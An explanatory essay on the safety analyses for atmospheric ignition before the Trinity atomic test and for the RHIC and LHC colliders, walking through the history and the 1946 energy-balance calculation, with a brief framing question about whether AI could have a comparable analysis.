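# Safety analyses made before the first atomic bomb test and particle colliders, and whether AI can have one

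## What is a catastrophe analysis, and what physics does a reader need?

In a catastrophe analysis, scientists work out before running an experiment whether it could cause irreversible global harm. The best-known examples concern the first atomic bombs and two particle colliders. One of the physicists who worked on the bombs feared they might ignite the atmosphere. The colliders drive beams of protons or atomic nuclei into each other at close to the speed of light.

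Engineers usually learn what is safe by trial. They load a beam until it breaks, or count how often a type of engine fails over thousands of flights, then correct the design. They can't learn this way about an event that would destroy the planet, because nobody would be left to make the correction. Past experiments that caused no harm are weak evidence about one that goes further than they did. A smaller trial may not reveal the danger either, just as heating a fuel to half its ignition temperature doesn't show that it can burn. The people who want to run the experiment therefore have to argue in advance, from what they already know, that the event will not happen. Advanced artificial intelligence poses the same difficulty if, as some researchers fear, an AI system could do irreversible harm.

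Most catastrophe analyses start from a proposed mechanism by which the experiment might cause a disaster. The analysts work out what conditions that mechanism would require, then compare them with what the experiment can produce or with what has already happened elsewhere in the universe.

### The cases

- 1942: At a meeting in Berkeley, California, of physicists planning an atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the fear that the explosion could start a nuclear chain reaction in the air. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, put the probability very low, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount.
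- July 1945: The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, exploded the first atomic device in the Trinity test in New Mexico. The atmosphere did not ignite.
- 1946: Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the atmospheric calculation in a classified Los Alamos report. It came a year after Trinity, but before the much larger hydrogen bombs that Teller already had in mind.
- 1999 to 2000: Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined the fears about it, and the machine started up in 2000.
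- 2003: Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003), in *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, did the same for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.
- 2008: Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, updated the 2003 study. According to CERN, the laboratory's governing Council received the update in June, shortly before the first beam.

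The collider reviews deal mainly with three hypothetical dangers. The first is a microscopic black hole that swallows the matter around it. The second is vacuum decay, in which empty space would change to a lower-energy state and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light. The third is the strangelet, a small lump of up, down and strange quarks. Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons, which contain only the up and down types. If strangelets existed and had certain properties, one might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

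### Fusion, and when it sustains itself

In fusion, two light nuclei collide, merge and often split again into different pieces. If the products are more tightly bound than the original nuclei, the reaction releases the difference in binding energy, mostly as motion of the products. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and the physicists of the 1940s worried most about nitrogen nuclei fusing with each other.

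Cold air does not do this, because every nucleus carries a positive electric charge and like charges repel. A nitrogen nucleus holds seven protons, so two of them repel each other forty-nine times as strongly as two single protons would at the same distance. The nuclear force that could bind them outweighs the repulsion only when they almost touch. Physicists call the repulsion they must overcome to get that close the Coulomb barrier. A nucleus without enough energy to overcome it still has a small chance of getting through, by a quantum effect called tunnelling, and that chance falls steeply as the nuclei slow down. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher traces the calculation of such chances to a 1928 paper by George Gamow.

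The cross section of two nuclei measures how readily they react, expressed as the effective target area that one presents to the other. Its unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which is close to the area a nucleus actually covers. The cross section also depends on energy, and for nuclei well below the top of the barrier it can be many powers of ten smaller than that area. Physicists get the true value by measurement, but at the time of the Trinity test nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen on nitrogen. When a value is unknown, an analyst can make a worst-case assumption, which means choosing a value that overstates the danger.

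Physicists in this field often give temperatures in units of energy. An electron-volt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Breaking a chemical bond takes a few eV, while nuclear processes involve millions of electron-volts (MeV). A temperature of 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion kelvin. The centre of the Sun, at some 15 million kelvin, is at little more than a thousandth of 1 MeV. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the matter created in the RHIC collider reaches around 1.6 trillion degrees, which is about 140 MeV, and that breaking up an ordinary nucleus takes one to a few MeV.

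Temperature describes an average. In any hot gas a minority of nuclei move much faster than the rest, and when the barrier is high those few do most of the fusing. To find the reaction rate, physicists therefore multiply the cross section σ by the relative speed v and average the product over the whole spread of speeds. If n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre, then

reactions per nucleus per second = n × ⟨σv⟩

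where the angle brackets stand for the average. Multiplying the number of reactions by the energy that each one releases gives the rate at which fusion heats the gas. Gamow and Teller first used this method in 1938, for stars, Wiescher and Langanke note, and Teller later turned it on the atmosphere.

Very hot air also loses energy, mainly through bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". At these temperatures atoms have separated into bare nuclei and free electrons. When an electron passes close to a nucleus, the nucleus deflects it, and the electron gives off radiation, here mostly X-rays. The atmosphere is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The inside of a star is opaque by comparison. Radiation takes millions of years to get out of the Sun, which is one reason a star can keep burning on a slow reaction.

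A fusion reaction sustains itself when fusion supplies energy to each newly heated region faster than the region loses it, so that the region can heat its neighbours. When the loss is greater, the burning dies out near where it began, however violent the start. A log pulled out of a campfire usually goes out for much the same reason, because it loses more heat than it makes. The ignition temperature is the temperature at which gain and loss are equal. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expressed the comparison as a safety factor, the rate at which hot air loses energy divided by the rate at which fusion supplies it. At a safety factor of 2, the air loses energy twice as fast as fusion replaces it, and below 1 the reaction can sustain itself.

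### Collisions and cosmic rays

The collider fears concern single collisions between particles. Energy packed into a very small volume might trigger something new, but the total amount of energy is a poor guide to the danger. A pitched baseball carries more than ten million times the energy of two gold nuclei colliding at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues point out that if total energy were what mattered, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than any accelerator experiment. They prefer to look at the energy with which the smallest constituents, the quarks and the gluons that bind them, meet each other. Earlier colliders had already exceeded RHIC on that measure. RHIC was new in the number of quarks that collide together, hundreds at once, and in the size of the region they heat.

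When a moving particle hits a stationary one, only part of its energy can go into making anything new. If a car runs into a parked one, the wreck slides on down the road, and the energy of that sliding does no damage in the crash. If two equal cars meet head-on at equal speed, the wreck stops where it is and all the energy goes into the damage. Particles behave the same way because momentum is conserved. The useful part is the centre-of-mass energy, which is the energy of the collision measured by an observer for whom the momenta of the two particles cancel out.

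For a particle of mass m₁ and energy E that strikes a particle of mass m₂ at rest, Jackson (2023), in *Kinematics*, gives the centre-of-mass energy, in units where the speed of light is 1, as

E_cm = √(m₁² + m₂² + 2Em₂)

At high energies the first two terms are negligible, and the collision energy grows only as the square root of the beam energy. Making a fixed-target collision ten times as energetic therefore takes a hundred times the beam energy. Two equal beams that meet head-on give the full 2E, which is why almost all modern machines collide two beams, according to the University of Manchester lecture notes *Targets*.

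The LHC's designers planned for protons of 7 TeV in each beam (1 TeV is a million MeV), giving 14 TeV in the centre of mass. A proton has a mass of 0.938 GeV, where 1 GeV is a thousand MeV. By the formula, a proton hitting another proton at rest would need about 10⁸ GeV, or 10¹⁷ eV, to match the LHC, which is some 15,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC beam. An LHC proton fired at a stationary one would produce a collision of only about 115 GeV, less than a hundredth of the energy of a head-on collision. The gap is smaller at RHIC, where 100 GeV for each proton or neutron in either beam corresponds to 20 TeV each on a stationary target.

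Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that some astronomical process has accelerated. They include protons of 10¹⁷ eV, an energy to which no machine accelerates protons, and the most energetic cosmic rays on record reach about 10²⁰ eV. At the rate Ellis and colleagues quote, a square kilometre of the Earth's surface receives a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ eV or more about once every half hour. Nuclei as heavy as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays than protons or iron, so the comparison with gold collisions at RHIC is less direct than the one with proton collisions at the LHC.

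### Three kinds of safety argument

With these concepts in place, the arguments in the bomb and collider analyses fall into three kinds.

The simplest argument is that established theory forbids the event. Under general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make a black hole because the gravitational pull between two colliding particles is far too weak. For RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues put the strength of gravity at 10⁻²² on a scale where 1 would make it as strong as the nuclear force, and at 10⁻³⁴ for quantum effects. An error of a factor of a thousand would not change the conclusion. The argument does depend on the theory holding under the conditions of the experiment. Some physicists have speculated that space has extra dimensions at very small distances, and in some versions of that idea gravity becomes strong at LHC energies.

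In an energy balance, the analyst assumes that the dangerous reaction will take place and calculates whether it can sustain itself. The 1946 report uses this method to assess whether the atmosphere could ignite. The method shows the margin of safety. If the energy loss is three times the gain, for example, the reaction would die out even if its cross section were twice the assumed value. But the margin is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it, and it includes only the gains and losses that the analyst has thought of.

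The last kind is the cosmic-ray argument, the inference that a collider is safe because nature has made the same or more violent collisions many times without disaster. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* quotes Edward Kolb, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago: "Nature has already done this experiment." Ellis and colleagues estimate that about 10¹⁷ proton collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over its planned life. They also estimate that the Earth has survived more than 3 × 10²² collisions with cosmic rays of at least LHC energy in 4.5 billion years, enough for about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. The argument does not require a theory of how a disaster would happen, and Ellis and colleagues add that the same reasoning could cover dangers that nobody has yet proposed.

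The cosmic-ray argument requires natural collisions to resemble artificial ones in every respect that matters, but their products move at different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, the products keep most of its forward motion. At the energy that matches the LHC, their centre of mass moves at within about one part in a hundred million of the speed of light. New heavy particles from a head-on collision in a collider tend to be slow. A fast particle might pass straight through the Earth where a slow one would stay, so the Earth's survival does not rule out danger from every hypothetical particle.

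Physicists have disagreed about whether a safety case should rest mainly on theory or on observation. Ellis and colleagues describe their method as empirical, meaning based on observation. Jaffe and colleagues do not regard the cosmic-ray evidence as central to their case on strangelets. They observe that a determined critic can always get around such evidence by giving the strangelet sufficiently odd properties, though those properties would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely to appear. On vacuum decay, however, they find it difficult to draw a compelling limit from theory alone, so they use the cosmic-ray evidence.

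## What did the physicists know about atmospheric ignition before the Trinity test?

The fear of igniting the atmosphere grew out of early work on the hydrogen bomb. Over lunch early in 1942, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller discussed whether a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. Teller's rough calculations left out the energy that very hot matter loses as radiation. They implied that the deuterium would burn, but also that the light elements in the Earth's crust would (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, *Manhattan District History*, 1961).

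Most of the well-known stories about what happened next come from memoirs and interviews from decades later. The fullest early account is the first volume of that official history, written in 1946 and 1947 by David Hawkins, a philosopher who worked as the project's historian. The Los Alamos laboratory distributed it in 1961 with a notice that nobody had verified its accuracy.

### The summer of 1942

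That summer J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to work out how to build a bomb. They spent a good part of the meeting on Teller's hydrogen bomb, and Teller also raised his fear about the nitrogen in the air. Philip Ball writes in Nautilus that Hans Bethe went through the calculations and found unjustified assumptions. One of these was probably the omission of radiation, since Hawkins states that by that summer the physicists understood energy transfer well enough to judge whether a hydrogen bomb could work.

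Accounts differ on how long this took Bethe. John Lestone, a present-day scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says Bethe went away and came back an hour later to say "rubbish". Robert Serber, who attended the meeting, remembered that Teller would bring in a bright idea each morning and Bethe would disprove it overnight. Bethe himself said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". These accounts have probably all become more dramatic in retelling, but they agree that he rejected the idea quickly.

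Oppenheimer took it more seriously. He went by train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, at Compton's holiday house on Otsego Lake in Michigan. Compton was a sensible person to ask because, according to Wiescher and Langanke, he was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons and on how very hot air cools. They date the trip to the summer of 1942, while Ball says Oppenheimer set out from Los Alamos in July 1943. The earlier date fits better because Oppenheimer was already passing news of the hydrogen bomb to Compton in July 1942, during the Berkeley meeting.

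Their conversation is known only from Compton's account. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), he recalled that he and Oppenheimer concluded that more experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not burn. They decided to continue with the bomb in the meantime because they feared that German scientists were building one. Ball finds the account a little odd because Compton seems to suggest that the discovery of fusion itself prompted the visit, although physicists had produced fusion in an accelerator ten years earlier. Bethe later said that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to go.

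### The work at Los Alamos

After Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. According to the Nuclear Museum, Konopinski was a professor at Indiana University who had belonged to the Berkeley group, although Wiescher and Langanke describe him as Teller's graduate student. In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Konopinski and a colleague showed ignition to be "incredibly impossible" and wrote "one or two very good papers" that settled the question.

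One of those papers may date from before the test. Later references mention an unpublished 1943 report on the subject by Konopinski and Teller, numbered LA-001, but it isn't clear what it contained. Bethe may equally have meant the 1946 report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller.

The best source for the result itself is Hawkins, who writes that "in the early period of the project" the physicists studied the danger very carefully and found that nitrogen fusing with nitrogen would be the easiest reaction to start. They assumed that every fusion would take the form that releases the most energy, and they used the highest cross section that theory allowed. Even at an assumed temperature of 3 MeV, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about a hundred times the temperature at which the deuterium reaction would begin, and even further above the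 temperature of a fission bomb. Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" had assured that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

Hawkins may have taken the factor of 60 from postwar work, since he was writing at about the time that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller produced their report. The timing of the conclusion is more certain, because he includes it in his outline of what the physicists knew when the laboratory opened, two years before Trinity.

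The hydrogen bomb work gave the physicists another reason for confidence. Teller's group was trying to ignite deuterium, which is far easier to fuse than nitrogen because each nucleus has only one positive charge. In February 1944 the laboratory's Governing Board heard that this might be difficult because the fuel would lose energy too readily. Teller had overlooked a process in which hot electrons pass energy to the light around them, and that energy then escapes. Further calculations confirmed the difficulty. By the time of the Trinity test, Teller's group had been unable for more than a year to show, even in calculations, that a fission bomb could ignite pure deuterium.

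### The date of the report

According to many popular accounts, the physicists finished a report before the test. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, says that Teller and Konopinski announced their findings six months before Trinity (that is, in January 1945) in a report called *Ignition of the Atmosphere With Nuclear Bombs*.

The report with that title, numbered LA-602, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. One listing gives April 1946, which is still nine months after the test. The report was not announced because it was secret, and it stayed classified until the 1970s. Ball gives 1973 as the year of its release, and Wiescher and Langanke give 1979.

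It is unclear why the three men wrote it when they did. They were certainly thinking about larger bombs. They may also have been responding to Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics at Harvard, who wrote to Bethe early in 1946 about the coming tests in the Pacific. Bridgman worried that a bomb exploded underwater might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe seemed weak to him. The laboratory's director forwarded his views to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. In March 1946 Bethe also published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on whether air or water could explode.

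Dating the report before the Trinity test implies that the physicists had a complete written analysis in July 1945, which they may not have had. It also makes the report's doubts look like doubts on the eve of the test. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They wrote that a year after Trinity, in a paper that also considered far more powerful bombs.

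### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, based on an interview with Compton. According to Buck, Compton told her that he would not have gone ahead if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above about three in a million. Calculation "proved the figures slightly less", she wrote, and the project continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

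Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied there in 1976 that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He believed that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton.

Buck attributed a limit to Compton and also claimed that somebody had calculated a probability just below it. The calculated probability is very hard to believe, because the physicists' method yields a safety factor, such as 60, and provides no way to convert that ratio into a probability of disaster. Neither Hawkins's account nor the one by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gives a probability.

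The limit is harder to dismiss. Compton may have chosen one privately in 1942, or he may have put a number on his earlier feelings when Buck asked about them seventeen years later. Bethe was not at the lake and could not have known everything Compton thought.

Buck may be an unreliable witness, however. Ball points out that many of her quotations repeat almost word for word what Compton had written in *Atomic Quest*, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Her article also seems inconsistent. It says Compton preferred "the slavery of the Nazis" to a gamble with the survival of mankind, which, read literally, rules out accepting even a three-in-a-million risk. HotAir accordingly retells her story as a demand that work stop if there were even the slightest chance. These accounts can't settle whether Compton ever named a limit, and they give no good reason to think that anyone at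 Los Alamos calculated the odds.

### The morning of the test

Inside Science, drawing on Bethe's 1991 interview, reports that by the day of the test, 16 July 1945, the physicists already knew that the atmosphere could not ignite. Fermi offered that day to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico, but his colleagues understood that he was joking.

James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of wartime science, watched the test expecting a quick, bright flash. Instead, the light seemed to fill the sky and last for seconds. In his account of the test, he said his first reaction was that "something had gone wrong", and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire. He added that people had once discussed this possibility and had joked about it a few minutes earlier.

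Conant's account is good evidence that people still had the idea in mind, but weaker evidence that they believed it. He was an administrator and a chemist who had not done the calculation, and he was describing his thoughts when the explosion looked different from what he expected.

### Were they unsure?

In the popular story, the scientists went ahead with the test without knowing whether it would destroy the world. In a milder version in the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer tells Groves that the chances are "near zero" and Groves answers that zero would be nice. Los Alamos National Laboratory says a version of this conversation took place, but the exchange it cites is one in which Bethe told Teller that the idea of atmospheric ignition was rubbish.

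The popular version has some basis. Before the test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse or done the further experiments that Compton remembered wanting. Wiescher and Langanke therefore conclude that physicists could not rule out ignition at the time, although Bethe's estimates showed that the bomb's temperature and pressure would be too low to cause it.

The gap in the measurements was less serious than it sounds, because the physicists had assumed the worst case. If Hawkins's figures do describe the wartime work, nitrogen would have had to fuse sixty times as readily as theory allowed before air at 3 MeV could keep burning, and the bomb would be less than a hundredth as hot as that. Unless the theory was wrong, a better measurement could only have widened the margin. There was still a real possibility of a mistake in the theory or the reasoning, but that is different from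 not knowing the answer.

Teller came close to admitting this in a letter to Fermi in October 1945. He wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. But he had also been the first to raise the alarm, and he was writing three months after the test. His letter suggests that the physicists were confident of their answer before Trinity but knew that it relied on extrapolation.

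## How does the 1946 calculation rule out a burning atmosphere?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in their August 1946 report. They first found that air, however hot, could not gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation, although the margin becomes thin at about 10 MeV, or 116 billion kelvin. They then calculated that heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb far larger than any then planned.

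### The condition for ignition

Burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The fragments from fusion keep the air hot by colliding with surrounding particles, but energy that reaches the electrons soon escapes as bremsstrahlung.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave two reasons why this radiation could not help to keep the air burning. One was that most of it would escape because air is so transparent to it. This is largely true of very energetic radiation, but the surrounding air absorbs the softer X-rays from an actual bomb within a few feet, according to the handbook chapter *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*.

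Their other reason holds even if the air is opaque. A region large enough to trap its own radiation would have to fill with radiation at the required temperature, and fusion could not provide nearly enough energy for that. Fusing all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air would release about 3.5 × 10²⁰ MeV. Filling the same volume with radiation at 1 MeV would take nearly 10³² MeV, more than 200 billion times as much. With only the energy from fusion, the radiation would reach about 16 million kelvin, roughly the temperature at the centre of the Sun, where nitrogen nuclei practically never fuse with each other.

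Much of the nuclear physics was uncertain in 1946, so the authors adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". For example, some of the fast fragments would fly out of the hot region and lose their energy to cold air, but the authors assumed that every fragment gave up its energy where it was made. They also assumed that all this energy went to other nuclei before any reached the electrons. This exaggerates the danger because it keeps the nuclei as hot as possible, and only nuclei can fuse.

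### The energy that fusion could supply

Nitrogen is the most dangerous part of the air because its nucleus is less tightly bound than those of the other common gases. An ordinary nitrogen nucleus has seven protons and seven neutrons, and nuclei with odd numbers of both tend to be weakly bound. Two nitrogen nuclei can release a good deal of energy by rearranging their particles into more stable nuclei. Oxygen, carbon and the rare gases can release little energy by comparison.

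Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. Merging into one silicon nucleus would release the most energy, about 27 MeV, but this is rare, and much of the energy would leave as gamma rays, which could not carry the reaction on. Far more often, the merged nucleus breaks into a heavy fragment and a light one. Wiescher and Langanke explain that the most energetic of these break-ups produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus of two protons and two neutrons. It releases 17.7 MeV. The 1946 authors assumed that every reaction released this much, although many would release less.

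They also needed a cross section, which nobody had measured. They chose 2 barns, the geometric cross section, which counts every collision in which the two nuclei touch as a reaction. This was a high value, because nuclei that touch may bounce apart without reacting. In the more extreme of their two calculations, they applied it to all collisions, even slow ones in which electrical repulsion would keep the nuclei from touching. That calculation therefore ignores this repulsion, called the Coulomb barrier, which is the main reason air does not burn.

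The rate at which fusion heats each nitrogen nucleus is then

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and ⟨σv⟩ is the average product of cross section and relative speed. The factor of one half is there because two nuclei share the energy of each reaction. With a constant cross section, only the speed depends on temperature, and it rises as the square root. The formula becomes

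gain = 0.42 √T MeV per microsecond

with the temperature T in MeV. At 10 MeV, for example, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, some 6 per cent of the speed of light. Multiplying that speed by 2 barns and by N gives 150,000 reactions per second for each nucleus, or one about every 7 microseconds. Half of 17.7 MeV every 7 microseconds comes to about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

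The authors' other calculation restored the barrier. Two nitrogen nuclei need a collision energy of 8 to 9 MeV to get over it. Above that energy, they kept the cross section at 2 barns. Below it, they reduced the cross section in proportion to the Gamow factor, the probability that the nuclei tunnel through. They derived formulas for low and high temperatures and integrated numerically in between.

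The barrier makes a very large difference in cooler air. The table shows the gain with a constant cross section, and the share of that gain from collisions energetic enough to clear a barrier of 8.5 MeV. That share is (1 + B/T)e^(−B/T), where B is the height of the barrier. Tunnelling increases it somewhat.

| Temperature of the nuclei | Gain with a constant cross section | Share from collisions above the barrier |
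|---|---|---|
| 1 MeV | 0.42 MeV per microsecond | 0.2% |
| 3 MeV | 0.73 MeV per microsecond | 23% |
| 10 MeV | 1.33 MeV per microsecond | 79% |

At still lower temperatures, almost all the fusion comes from tunnelling, and the rate falls steeply as the air cools. It drops by a factor of roughly a hundred million between 0.2 MeV and 0.1 MeV. The barrier therefore protects the atmosphere very well at the temperatures that bombs produce. It offers hardly any protection at 10 MeV, where the safety margin is smallest, because most of the collisions that matter have enough energy to clear it, so the two calculations nearly agree there.

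### Protons and secondary reactions

A proton carries only one positive charge, so it can approach a nitrogen nucleus much more easily than another nitrogen nucleus can. Dry air contains little hydrogen, whose nucleus is usually a single proton, but water contains plenty. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller pointed out that a large explosion could raise clouds of steam over the ocean.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concludes that reactions between protons and nitrogen would not change the result. The geometric cross section of a proton and a nitrogen nucleus is about 1 barn, half the figure used for two nitrogen nuclei, and the proton reactions also release less energy. One of these reactions requires nitrogen-15, an isotope with an extra neutron that makes up less than half a per cent of natural nitrogen.

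"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers secondary reactions. A fragment from one fusion might strike another nitrogen nucleus and cause a second reaction before sharing its energy with the surrounding air. If this happened often enough, reaction rates averaged over a hot gas would understate the danger.

Experimenters had fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen, at energies of up to several MeV, and found that it reacts readily only at certain widely spaced energies. Even at those energies, the cross section was only about an eighth of a barn. The authors had no comparable data for protons at these energies, but expected them to behave much like neutrons. An eighth of a barn is a sixteenth of the cross section they had assumed for nitrogen on nitrogen, so they judged that the overestimate in the main calculation was more than enough to account for the secondary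 reactions. This is one of the better-supported steps in the 1946 report, but it relies on the measurements having missed no large peak, and the measurements did not reach the full energy of the fastest fragments.

### The energy lost as radiation

The loss depends on the temperature of the electrons, which can differ from that of the nuclei. Two particles of similar mass exchange energy efficiently when they collide. An electron is about 25,000 times lighter than a nitrogen nucleus, so it gains very little energy from the nucleus in one collision, much as a table-tennis ball gains little from a bowling ball. The nuclei therefore quickly reach a common temperature, Tₙ, while the electrons stay at a lower temperature, Tₑ.

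For electrons that are not too hot, the authors gave the bremsstrahlung loss per nitrogen nucleus as approximately

loss = 1.7 √Tₑ MeV per microsecond

Electrons at about 1 MeV move at close to the speed of light, and this formula understates how fast they radiate. The authors replaced it with a relativistic formula, in which the loss eventually grows in proportion to Tₑ itself.

The electron temperature comes from a balance. Nuclei pass energy to the electrons at a rate that depends on the difference in temperature, and the electrons radiate it away. If they radiated less than they received, they would heat up. Hotter electrons radiate more. They also receive less, because a fast electron passes a nucleus too quickly to pick up much energy. Both effects push the electrons towards the temperature at which the two rates are equal:

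energy passed from nuclei to electrons = energy radiated by electrons

For electrons well below the speed of light, the standard expression for the left-hand side is proportional to (Tₙ − Tₑ)/Tₑ^(3/2). The loss is proportional to √Tₑ, and equating the two shows that Tₑ rises only as about the square root of Tₙ. If the nuclei are four times as hot, the electrons are about twice as hot. When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons are well below 1 MeV.

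This temperature gap makes the margin much thinner. If electrons and nuclei were equally hot, the two formulas above would give a loss of 1.7 √T against a gain of 0.42 √T. The loss would be four times the gain even with no Coulomb barrier, and relativistic effects would increase that ratio. Because the electrons stay cooler, the air loses energy more slowly. The authors could have assumed equal temperatures and reported a larger margin, but that would have gone against their policy.

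The same point may explain the factor of 60 that Hawkins gave for air at 3 MeV. Electrons at 3 MeV radiate about ten times as fast as electrons in balance with nuclei at 3 MeV. If the earlier estimate assumed that electrons and nuclei were at the same temperature, its margin would have been much larger than the one in the 1946 report.

### The safety factor

The safety factor at each temperature is the energy loss divided by the energy gain. With the barrier included, it is in the thousands or higher when the nuclei are well below 1 MeV. It falls quickly as the air gets hotter and more nuclei clear the barrier. Just above 10 MeV it reaches about 1.6, the lowest value in the paper. At that point, fusion supplies each nitrogen nucleus with about 1.3 MeV per microsecond, and radiation removes about 2.1.

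They called the fall in the safety factor the only disquieting feature of their result. A margin of 60 per cent sounds small when life on Earth is at stake, since an engineer might want more than that for a footbridge.

But the safety factor of 1.6 already includes the exaggerated assumptions. For the air to burn at 10 MeV, the true cross section would have to be at least 3.2 barns, more than the geometric area of the colliding nuclei, and every reaction would still have to release the full 17.7 MeV. Later experiments described by Wiescher and Langanke found nitrogen less reactive than the authors had assumed. If the true cross section were half a barn, for example, the same calculation would give a safety factor above 6.

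The exaggerations do not protect against every kind of mistake, because they all concern the energy gained or how particles share energy. If the authors had overestimated bremsstrahlung by 40 per cent, the margin at 10 MeV would have nearly disappeared, leaving only the generous cross section to cover the error. The report contains no separate allowance for such an error, but it is unlikely, because bremsstrahlung follows from the well-tested theory of electrons and light, and physicists in 1946 understood it much better than nitrogen fusion.

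The result also holds for compressed air. Compression brings particles closer together, so nuclei collide with each other more often, and electrons collide with nuclei more often in the same proportion. The energy gained from nuclear reactions and the energy lost as radiation rise together, and their ratio hardly changes. A shock wave from the bomb could therefore speed up both processes without bringing the air closer to ignition.

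### Heating enough air

The calculation so far takes the air's temperature as given. A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air, because fast particles escape from a small one before they can pass on their energy. For the minimum size, the authors used the distance an alpha particle from nitrogen fusion would travel in the hot air before giving up much of its energy to other nuclei, which they estimated at 57 metres. In cold air, electrons would stop the same alpha particle within a metre, but very hot electrons take much less energy from it.

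A sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres and contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone takes 6 × 10³² MeV. The electrons, which are cooler but more numerous, bring the total to a little under 10³³ MeV.

Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. Heating the sphere would therefore take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms, even if all the energy went into heating the nuclei in the air. But most of the energy inside a fission bomb is already radiation, and by the 1946 estimate at most 1 per cent could go towards heating the nuclei. This raises the requirement to some 150 million kilograms.

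The Trinity bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, the energy released by the fission of roughly one kilogram of material. That was too small to ignite the atmosphere by a factor of more than a million on the most generous assumption, and more than a hundred million on the paper's own estimate.

The temperatures in a fission explosion are also far below 10 MeV. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions* gives a maximum of several tens of millions of degrees for the bomb material, which is at least a thousand times lower. The surrounding air reaches only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke. At those temperatures the Coulomb barrier is fully effective, and the safety factor is so large that its exact value doesn't matter in practice.

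A hydrogen bomb looked more dangerous to the authors, and not only because of its size. Bremsstrahlung increases with the square of the charge on the nucleus, and a deuterium nucleus has a charge of one, while nitrogen has seven. Burning deuterium therefore turns much less of its energy into radiation and leaves more to heat the air. Even so, they estimated that the bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to ignite the atmosphere, the volume of a cube ten metres on each side.

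They also considered another reaction, in which two nitrogen nuclei become one of carbon and one of oxygen. These products carry more charge than alpha particles and give up their energy over a shorter distance, so a sphere with a radius of only 7 metres might be enough. Its volume is about one 540th of the larger sphere's. By the same arithmetic, heating it would take the complete fission of less than 3,000 kilograms, or about 300,000 kilograms at 1 per cent efficiency. That is still far beyond the bombs of 1946, but much less implausible than 150 million kilograms.

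However, turning nitrogen into carbon and oxygen releases only about 10.5 MeV. If every reaction went this way, fusion would heat the air correspondingly less, and the lowest safety factor would rise from 1.6 to more than 2.5. Here most of the protection comes from the energy balance, with less from the difficulty of heating the air.

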